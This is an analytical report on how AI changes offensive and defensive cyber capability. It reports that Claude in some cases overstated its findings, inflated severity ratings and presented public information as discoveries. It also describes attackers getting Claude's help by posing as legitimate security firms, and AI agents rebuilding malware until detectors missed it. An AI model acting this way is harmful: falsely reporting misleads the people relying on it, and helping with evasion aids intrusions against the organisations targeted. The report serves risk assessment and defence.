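Participants in the trial used 2025 models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. RAND published the results in May 2026, and its own follow-up made them out of date within a month. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, compared with the eight hours people in the trial were given, and the whole set cost less than $20.

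The follow-up tested the AI rather than its effect on people. The researchers wrote simple prompts that needed no real knowledge of hacking, but they stepped in when a process got stuck, and a novice would also have to notice when that happened. One model also built on another's progress on the same target, so at least one of the times may be too short. Neither problem comes close to explaining the change from almost nobody finishing the harder chains to an agent finishing all of them.

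An analyst can therefore no longer use the trial's small gains to estimate what a novice could do now. For a weak target, a better estimate starts from the agent's success rate and lowers it to account for the steps the novice still has to do, such as installing the agent, choosing a victim and collecting the money. Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They add that the challenges had no active defenders, so the success rate at a monitored firm would be lower.

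No recent randomised trial seems to have tested novices using agents, though that would be the most useful trial to run. Existing experiments are too old to substitute for it. For example, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes one from June 2023 in which people with different levels of experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines.

### Two state campaigns

The best-documented case of a state team using AI is the espionage campaign that received the maximum risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among the group's roughly 30 targets.

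The human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for legitimate security companies. They later approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to move through the network, and the choice of what data to take and keep. Claude did most of the work between these decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the human spent five to 20 minutes.

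These figures fit a team limited by labour. An operator who spends ten minutes on every two hours of Claude's work could in principle supervise 12 targets at once. In practice the number would be lower, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the 30 targets the group could have entered without AI, so the case can't show how much AI changed the group's chance of success.

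The campaign also shows how using AI can expose a spying operation. The group used a commercial model, which let Anthropic, an American company, see its work. Anthropic banned the group's accounts and notified victims over the following ten days. The group could avoid this by running a model on its own machines, but that model might be weaker.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more recent case. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attacker targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority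 in North Africa.

AI helped at every stage. It built target lists, set up and ran phishing campaigns, carried out parts of the intrusions, registered devices to keep access, and extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of data. The human operators intervened mainly to improve the instructions for these workflows. They also kept control of target selection, according to Saxton (2026) in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*.

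What stands out is how the attacker maintained its malware. AI agents checked whether security products detected it and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. A skilled team could already do this by hand, so the gain is in speed, but the value of that speed depends on the defender. Suppose each new version works until defenders learn to detect it, and the attacker then needs ten days to rebuild it by hand or one day with AI:

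| Time defenders need to detect each version | Share of time the malware works, rebuilt by hand | Share of time it works, rebuilt by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 67% | 95% |
| 2 days | 17% | 67% |

Rebuilding the malware ten times faster multiplies the share of time it is useful by about 1.4 against the slow defender and by four against the fast one. AI may therefore help state teams most against the well-defended targets that used to be hardest for them. Saxton points out that faster rebuilding threatens only detection rules written for a particular known file. Rules that look for suspicious behaviour should last longer, because a rebuilt program still has to steal credentials or copy data.

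### Undergraduates and a lone hacktivist

The same report describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that included two undergraduates. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, stole student data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. One of its AI workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the work continued while the operators were away.

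CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic's report shows AI removing the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The students are a poor example of this because they weren't novices: both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They look more like junior professionals who used AI to produce as much as a larger team. The word "possible" also matters because Claude had often overstated its findings for GTG-1002, although the group did confirm several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory.

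Decisions were divided in similar ways in all three campaigns:

| Stage | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Humans | Humans | Humans set the scope; AI searches added targets |
| Reconnaissance | AI, almost alone | AI | AI, running continuously |
| Preparing tools | AI, mostly with existing open-source tools | AI built and repaired malware | AI looked for flaws and wrote exploits |
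| Initial access | AI, after human approval | AI ran the phishing and parts of the intrusions | AI, with humans joining some intrusions |
| Work inside the network | AI, after humans approved the use of stolen credentials | AI, under human direction | AI, with humans closely involved |
| Data theft | AI sorted the data; humans approved what to take | AI extracted and organised the data | AI copied data out |

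A French-speaking hacktivist in the same report may be closer to a low-resource attacker. The hacktivist used stolen access to AI models to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, according to Saxton. One attack exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software. But Anthropic doesn't establish what the hacktivist could have done without AI, and someone who got into a third of their targets may already have been quite skilled.

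The clearest signs of low skill come from criminals Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. These operators often gave AI a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen credential, and let it work out the rest. Anthropic says they often may not have understood the networks they were in. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

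Anthropic calls these its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. They show what some people achieved with AI but not how many others tried and failed, and the same is true of the careless attackers behind CrowdStrike's commodity claim.

### Levelling, multiplication or orchestration

People draw three different conclusions from this evidence. The first is that AI reduces the advantage skilled attackers have over unskilled ones. As Anthropic puts it, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". RAND's follow-up best supports this conclusion, because an agent that finishes the challenges with a simple prompt leaves little for an expert to add. The chatbot trial also supports it, but only weakly.

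The second is that AI multiplies the abilities of people who are already skilled. An expert can tell when an agent has invented a result, choose better targets and run several agents at once. The main evidence is NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest on the Hack The Box training platform, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without it, compared with up to 1.4 times across all teams.

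The same contest also provides evidence for levelling. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI's advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the share of attempted challenges a team solves and the other concerns the number it solves. Suppose a weak team goes from solving two of the ten challenges it attempts to solving four of ten, while a strong team goes from eight of nine to 33 of 36. The weak team's solve rate doubles and the strong team's hardly changes, but the strong team solves about four times as many challenges as before.

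NeuroGrid wasn't a randomised trial, however. About 73% of teams with AI finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of those without, but teams that could set up agents for a contest may have been better to begin with. If the organisers ranked teams by their results, a team's rank reflects both its original skill and how much AI helped it.

The third conclusion is that the most important ability is orchestrating agents, or linking them so they can carry an attack from one stage to the next. Guru and colleagues found that attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28), so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. GTG-1002 fits this conclusion because the group relied mostly on existing tools and put its own effort into connecting them. But the risk score doesn't measure success, and a rough grading of skill would make any correlation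 look weaker than it is.

Orchestration may also be a temporary advantage. Anthropic reports that free attack frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Once anyone can download such a framework, being able to build one is no longer an advantage.

The evidence now best supports levelling as an explanation of success against weakly defended targets, and multiplication as an explanation of how much work a skilled team can do. Orchestration probably explains more about 2025 than about the end of 2026. A trial could test all three by having novices and experts attack a network with live defenders, using either no AI, a plain agent or a ready-made framework. If levelling is right, AI should narrow the gap in success rates between novices and experts. If multiplication is right, AI should widen the gap in the number of attacks they complete. If orchestration matters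 most, both groups should do much better with the framework than with the plain agent.

### The UK's official assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has assessed AI's effect by type of attacker since January 2024, when it sorted attackers into three groups: highly capable states; capable states, organised criminals and companies that sell to states; and less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists. It judged that both the use of AI and the uplift from it were uneven across these groups. In 2025, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable more state and non-state attackers to break into systems.

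The agency's current projections run to 2028. Its annual review, published in November 2026, says that China, Russia and other states are "highly likely" to use AI routinely in cyber operations by then (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*), which in British intelligence assessments means a probability of about 80–90%. The NCSC considers it equally likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It names China as the state best placed to use AI against such infrastructure.

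The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It links the rise to free attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The frameworks work faster than people and search more thoroughly, but they exploit familiar weaknesses and give the typical attacker no new abilities. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

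This is compatible with a large uplift for novices. If AI gives novices abilities that the typical attacker already had, more people will carry out the same kinds of attacks. A rise in the number of attackers would therefore be better evidence of levelling than a new technique would be. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that when the review came out, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly found flaws. The rise in attackers may therefore have only just begun.

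The NCSC's tone has since become more urgent. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two AI models had solved the hardest range AISI has built, which had no planted flaw. Designers of earlier ranges had ensured that a complete attack route existed, so this result is stronger evidence about well-defended targets. Such models could allow a state team to break into more organisations. Once novices can use them without effective safeguards, an analyst should raise the estimated chance that novices get into well-maintained systems as well as neglected ones.

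## Placing defenders' gains on the same stages

The estimates so far mostly assume that attackers get better tools while defences stay the same. Defenders can use the same AI, so a fair estimate has to count their gains at the same stages as the attackers'. This takes some work because the standard guides to defence are organised by what a company does rather than by what an intruder is trying to do.

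### Two catalogues of defensive work

The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists the six functions of version 2.0 as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. At the pump firm, the board's decision about who may shut down the ordering system in an emergency falls under govern, and listing the servers and the accounts that can reach them falls under identify. A second login check falls under protect, an alarm on the backup machine under detect, and disabling the clerk's account under respond. Rebuilding the ordering system from backups falls under recover.

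MITRE's D3FEND, a companion to ATT&CK, is more detailed. ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework* describes a catalogue of more than 200 defensive techniques in seven groups. The last column of the table below gives the closest CSF function for each group.

| D3FEND group | Aim | Example at the pump firm | Closest CSF function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Understand the system | Map which accounts can reach which machines | Identify |
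| Harden | Make an attack harder, usually in advance | Remove passwords from shared folders | Protect |
| Detect | Notice an intruder | Flag a login to the backup machine from the accounts department | Detect |
| Isolate | Put up barriers | Separate the office computers from the backups | Protect, or respond during an attack |
| Deceive | Lure the intruder somewhere the firm is watching | Plant a fake administrator account | Detect |
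| Evict | Remove the intruder | Cancel the stolen password | Respond |
| Restore | Return the system to a working state | Rebuild from backups | Recover |

D3FEND connects defences to attacks through "digital artifacts", things in a system that both involve, such as files, user accounts and network traffic. As Trackr.Live explains, a countermeasure that observes an artifact addresses the attack techniques that produce it. For example, an intruder who logs in to the file server with a stolen password creates a login session, so countermeasures that analyse or end login sessions are candidates for stopping that technique. These links make it quicker to list possible defences, but they show only that a defence and an attack involve the same artifact, not how often the defence succeeds.

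MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* shows that D3FEND moved to version 19 of ATT&CK in July 2026. An analyst who took the stages from version 20 should check whether D3FEND covers the newer techniques yet.

### NIST's profile for AI

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft for NIST, applies the CSF to AI. It covers three areas: protecting a firm's own AI systems ("secure"), using AI for defence ("defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("thwart"). A table for each CSF function shows the three side by side. In an analysis by stage, the "defend" entries are relevant to defenders' gains and the "thwart" entries to attackers'. "Secure" matters too, because every AI tool a firm installs is one more thing to attack. In Unit 42's case, for example, the intruder ran part of the attack on the victim's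 own AI accounts.

NIST has not finished the profile. It took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May, but its *Cyber SI Profile* still lists the status as reviewing comments. "SI" stands for superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a presidential order in September required federal agencies to use that word instead of "artificial intelligence". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) had listed the need for consistent AI terms among the main themes of a January meeting.

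The draft is useful as a checklist, but it is meant to help organisations set priorities, so an analyst will have to look elsewhere for the size of AI's effect. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes another NIST draft, a guide to using AI for CSF analysis and reporting, which might save some labour under the Govern function.

### From one stage to a list of gains

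The mapping itself has five steps:

1. Take one stage from the attacker's list, with the result that completes it.
2. List the countermeasures that could prevent or interrupt that result, starting with the ones D3FEND links to the techniques involved.
3. Assign each countermeasure to the CSF function it serves at this firm.
4. Record what AI improves (the chance that the countermeasure works, the labour, the speed or the number of cases it can handle), by how much, and compared with what.
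5. Record who still has to act before the improvement changes anything.

Through lateral movement at the pump firm, an intruder who controls the clerk's computer reaches the machine that holds the backups. Some of the evidence comes from AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, in which AI models attacked a copy of AISI's research platform.

| Countermeasure | CSF function | What AI improves | By how much | Who must still act |
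|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the routes to the backups | Identify | Finds routes that people overlook | One five-step route for under £150 in AISI's exercise | An engineer, who checks each route and closes it |
| Remove stored passwords and unneeded rights | Protect | Labour of searching files and settings | Unknown; the firm could time a search of its own folders | The administrator, whose programs may rely on them |
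| Separate the backups from the office network | Protect | Labour of writing and testing the rules | Unknown | The IT manager, who has to accept some disruption |
| Watch for unusual logins | Detect | Share of real alarms that somebody notices, especially at night | Depends on the tool; one in AISI's exercise noticed nothing | Whoever is on call |
| Plant a fake administrator account | Detect | Labour of making convincing decoys | Unknown | Whoever is on call |
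| Cut off the clerk's computer and cancel the password | Respond | Speed | Perhaps from hours to seconds, if software may act alone | A manager, unless the firm has approved the action in advance |

Leaving an entry as "unknown" is better than filling it with a figure from a vendor's brochure. Even invented numbers can help the table show which unknowns matter. Suppose a usable route to the backups exists 60% of the time, and defenders notice half of the intruders who have a route and stop one in five of those in time. Intruders then reach the backups 54% of the time (60% × (1 − 50% × 20%)).

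| What AI changes | A route exists | Somebody notices | The response is in time | Intruder reaches the backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | 20% | 54% |
| Finds routes, and engineers close some | 40% | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| Improves monitoring | 60% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cuts off machines without waiting | 60% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Monitoring and cutting off | 60% | 80% | 80% | 22% |
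| All three | 40% | 80% | 80% | 14% |

Better monitoring on its own lowers the intruder's chances by only about four percentage points, because the response still usually comes too late. At a firm that already responds quickly, the same improvement lowers them by 14 points. If AI finds the routes but nobody closes them, the intruder's chances stay at 54%.

The last column can replace the old estimate for lateral movement in the attack chain. If the old estimate came from real incidents, the analyst should adjust only the part that AI changes, to avoid counting the same defences twice.

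### Where functions and stages don't line up

Governing doesn't correspond to any one stage of an attack, but it can determine the figures for several stages. In the example, the share of responses made in time rose from 20% to 80% only because somebody had given software permission to disconnect machines. The analyst should count the gain at the stage where it appears and name the decision behind it in the "who must still act" column. Otherwise the firm may buy the software without giving it that permission.

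Recovery comes after the last technical stage. Good backups, for example, don't prevent encryption, so their effect belongs in the estimates of damage and payment.

One control can also act at several stages. If a second login check halves an intruder's chances both at entry and on the way to the file server, multiplying the two reductions would overstate its effect, because an intruder who got past it once by stealing a logged-in session may be able to do so again.

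A checklist of covered boxes is easy to produce but also easy to misread. dogesec, a website that explains both MITRE catalogues, notes that D3FEND's groups are defenders' goals, not phases of an attack, and warns separately that "Detection coverage is not the same as defensive coverage". In AISI's exercise, two systems that would both fill the "detect" box gave different results. AISI's commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system flagged repeated attempts to take over credentials and some unexpected network traffic.

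### Finding and fixing flaws

AI's effect on defence is easiest to see in the search for software flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in 2025, automated systems found 77% and patched 61% of the flaws the organisers had planted.

The ratio is much worse in real open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws that Claude models, including Mythos Preview, find there. The May figures for reports and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

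| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog has tripled even though the share patched has doubled, partly because people have to check the findings first. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 94% of those as real. Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had then reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says others were waiting because nobody had time to report them, and it calls human review the "rate limiting step".

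The maintainers are short of time too. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security work for nearly three weeks in September and October to let its people rest. Unpaid volunteers do most of that work. The foundation published a record number of flaws in September, although the pause began on the 17th.

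### How good are the findings?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much harsher account and counts only 217 fixes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) attributes the difference to two ways of counting. Anthropic lists 217 findings as fixed, whereas the total of 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is better for judging security.

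Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate on this list as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, is therefore a reason to think the headline total is too high. VulnCheck takes the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but that looks wrong, because a match between Anthropic's own findings is not evidence of what outsiders found or fixed.

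VulnCheck is more convincing about quality. The maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged the other nine. That service can send reports without an outside check if a project asks for them. The 94% figure applies only to findings that a security firm has reviewed, which are about 17% of the total. It also counts real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Severity ratings are another weak point. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

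Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck therefore doubts that the flaws were much use to attackers, but a successful defence would also keep the number low, because defenders look for flaws early to fix them before anyone exploits them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained about the lack of detail behind the early figures, and outsiders still can't see what Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own software.

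### Who can change the code

The partners' disclosures suggest that flaws are fixed much faster when the finder owns the code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. That was more than three times as many patches as the open-source effort had produced by November. The companies' flaws may have been less serious on average, but the comparison suggests that permission to change the code can matter more than the quality of the model.

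Careful checking also seems to help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen runs a smaller scheme that checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed about 80% of its 120 reports, though someone running a small scheme can choose responsive projects.

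The headroom calculation for attackers works for defenders too. If AI finds 80% of the flaws in software that the pump firm uses, maintainers fix 12% of those, and the firm installs 65% of the fixes within four weeks, then the firm closes about six of every 100 flaws. The 65% is the share of known flaws closed within four weeks in Verizon's data for 2025.

| Improvement | Flaws closed out of 100 |
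|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| AI finds every flaw | 8 |
| Maintainers fix every flaw that AI finds | 52 |
| The firm installs every fix within four weeks | 10 |

These rates come from different sources and shouldn't be taken as a forecast. But a flaw-finding model would have to improve a great deal to help the pump firm as much as a few more people writing patches would, or AI whose patches maintainers were willing to accept.

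### Finding routes through a network

AISI's exercise is closer to what an ordinary company could do, because staff looked for bad settings in AISI's own systems, which AISI could fix itself. Over two weeks, they tried three methods on a staging copy of the platform that had the same defences as the real one but no real data. They asked a coding agent to review the source code. They ran an autonomous agent that started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data it shouldn't see. They also had a security researcher work with a model and approve each of its actions.

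Both of the methods that tested the live system found the same unexpected weakness. An ordinary user could chain five steps to gain more rights, move through the environment and read other people's data without those people doing anything. One model found the weakness for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of AI time. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

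The code review took the most human time, although it had looked like the least work at first. It produced the most warnings rated high or critical, but many were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some described trade-offs AISI had made on purpose. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which warnings were real problems. An estimate of defensive uplift should therefore include their hours, just as an estimate for attackers should include the hours spent checking an agent's false claims.

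The exercise is good evidence that a capable organisation can find a serious route cheaply, and it produced a fix, which a benchmark score doesn't. But it doesn't show how much AI improved on a human tester, because AISI didn't run a comparison without AI, or what share of the platform's weaknesses the models found.

### Sorting alerts

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes defenders using AI to analyse large amounts of network data quickly, including traffic. GAO also reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging generative AI's abilities in attack or defence. One company's figures for triage (deciding which alerts deserve attention) may therefore not be comparable with another's.

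Two individual cases are encouraging, though neither has a comparison group. While investigating an intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed it in hours instead of days. At a bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. A proper trial would give analysts the same recorded alerts with and without AI, then measure how long they took and how many intrusions they missed.

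The usefulness of such a tool depends on how many false alarms it leaves. Suppose a firm's systems raise 1,000 alerts in a month, two of them from a real intruder. An AI tool that keeps those two and dismisses 99% of the others leaves 12 alerts, so one in six is real, while a tool that dismisses only 90% leaves about 102, so one in 51 is real. Both tools save a great deal of reading, but only the first leaves a list short enough for a small firm to investigate properly. Neither is much use if it sometimes dismisses the real alerts.

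### Acting on them

A tool that is accurate enough to sort alerts may not be accurate enough to act on them. Suppose waiting for a person's approval raises the chance of a successful ransomware attack by 30 percentage points, and the attack would cost the firm $800,000, close to SaferAI's baseline for small firms. Waiting for approval on a real alert then costs $240,000 on average. If disconnecting the clerk's computer costs $200 in lost work, software should do it without waiting as long as at least one alert in 1,200 is real. If stopping the ordering system costs $20,000, at least one alert in 12 has to be real. The better of the two tools above is accurate enough to do both, while the worse one should only disconnect the clerk's computer.

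One of GAO's policy options is to require human authorisation for consequential AI actions. The example suggests setting this requirement separately for each machine. A blanket requirement would bring back the delay that hurt DIVD, which detected its intruders in 19 minutes but took another 28 hours to contain them. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) proposes a similar approach, in which agents handle routine cases and pass ambiguous or high-impact ones to people.

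Li and Zhu also describe a reason to wait that is unrelated to accuracy. Cutting off a machine at once reduces the risk but may alert the intruder. Letting the intruder continue in a controlled environment can reveal what they want and where else they have been. That made sense against a patient spy, but if the intruder is an agent that can steal passwords within minutes, the pump firm would probably do better to cut it off at once and investigate afterwards.

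### Recovery

AI can speed up the reading and deciding involved in recovery, such as working out which machines an intruder touched. Suppose a firm's recovery takes nine days: three to establish what happened, four to copy data back and two to test everything. If AI cuts the first part to half a day, the firm is running again after six and a half days. Disk speed still limits the copying, and if the intruder has destroyed every backup, there may be nothing to copy.

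A firm is also most likely to discover during recovery that it depended on an AI tool the intruder has disabled. GAO's options include keeping a fallback for critical security work, such as fixed rules or manual procedures, in case an AI system fails or becomes unavailable. An analyst can test for this dependence by estimating the recovery time with and without the firm's AI tools.

### Organisations that adopt late

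Most of the evidence so far comes from organisations that are unusually good at security. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the debate about AI and cyber defence has little to do with other organisations. They use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In UK government figures they cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

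Neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble for these firms, because attacks took skilled labour and there were far more weak firms than skilled attackers. In a hypothetical example, an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of earning a $100,000 ransom, so it is worth $2,000 on average. A criminal whose time costs $3,000 per attack will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's defences haven't changed. A baseline built from past attacks would badly understate the danger, because the firm's best protection was that attacking it was unprofitable.

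Murphy and Stone draw on earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. To see why, suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
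| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

The attacker gains from the first improvements in AI and loses from the later ones. A large software company that fixes the flaws it finds may be close to the later rows. A late adopter can't count on reaching them, because it may not look for flaws, or may leave them open after someone else publishes a fix. In that case, each improvement in AI gives the attacker more flaws to use.

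Late adopters get some protection without any effort. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw before release, every customer benefits. This helps less with old products that vendors no longer support, or with software a firm has written for itself, and it doesn't help with the clerk's password. Murphy and Stone expect many late adopters to invest only after they have suffered serious damage. An assessment that covers a whole economy should therefore make separate estimates for early and late adopters and weight them by the number of firms in each group.

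### Does the defender have the advantage?

A defender knows the network, can get new models first and has many chances to break an attack chain. These advantages are real but smaller in practice than they sound.

Defenders can give an AI model permission to test everything, along with source code and settings that an intruder would have to work out. In AISI's exercise, however, the method that relied on source code gave the noisiest results. The five-step route came from testing the live system with an ordinary user's access, which an intruder with a stolen account would also have. AISI's inside knowledge was more useful afterwards, when engineers were judging the findings and making repairs. Knowledge of the network is therefore an advantage mainly for a firm that tests its systems before an intruder does and employs someone who understands the findings.

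Early access is easier to arrange. Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation before any general release, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. But a head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws before it ends. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend, and seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them. The partners may have done much better with their own code, and a head start looks like a good policy for organisations that can use it. It may do some harm to those that haven't installed the published patches, because the patches also show attackers where to look for flaws.

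A long chain of steps helps defenders most when they break it before an attack. AISI could have blocked its five-step attack by fixing any one of the steps, with no time pressure in choosing which. During an attack, defenders have far less time, especially against agents.

Defenders' gains therefore look largest under identify and protect, at organisations that control their own systems and can change them within days. They look smallest under respond, wherever a person has to approve each action. For late adopters, the balance at most stages has probably moved towards attackers in 2026, and it will not move back just because other people's AI finds more flaws, unless the fixes are installed. The time from a flaw's discovery to an installed fix at ordinary firms would measure progress better than the number of flaws found, and regulators or insurers could collect this data now.
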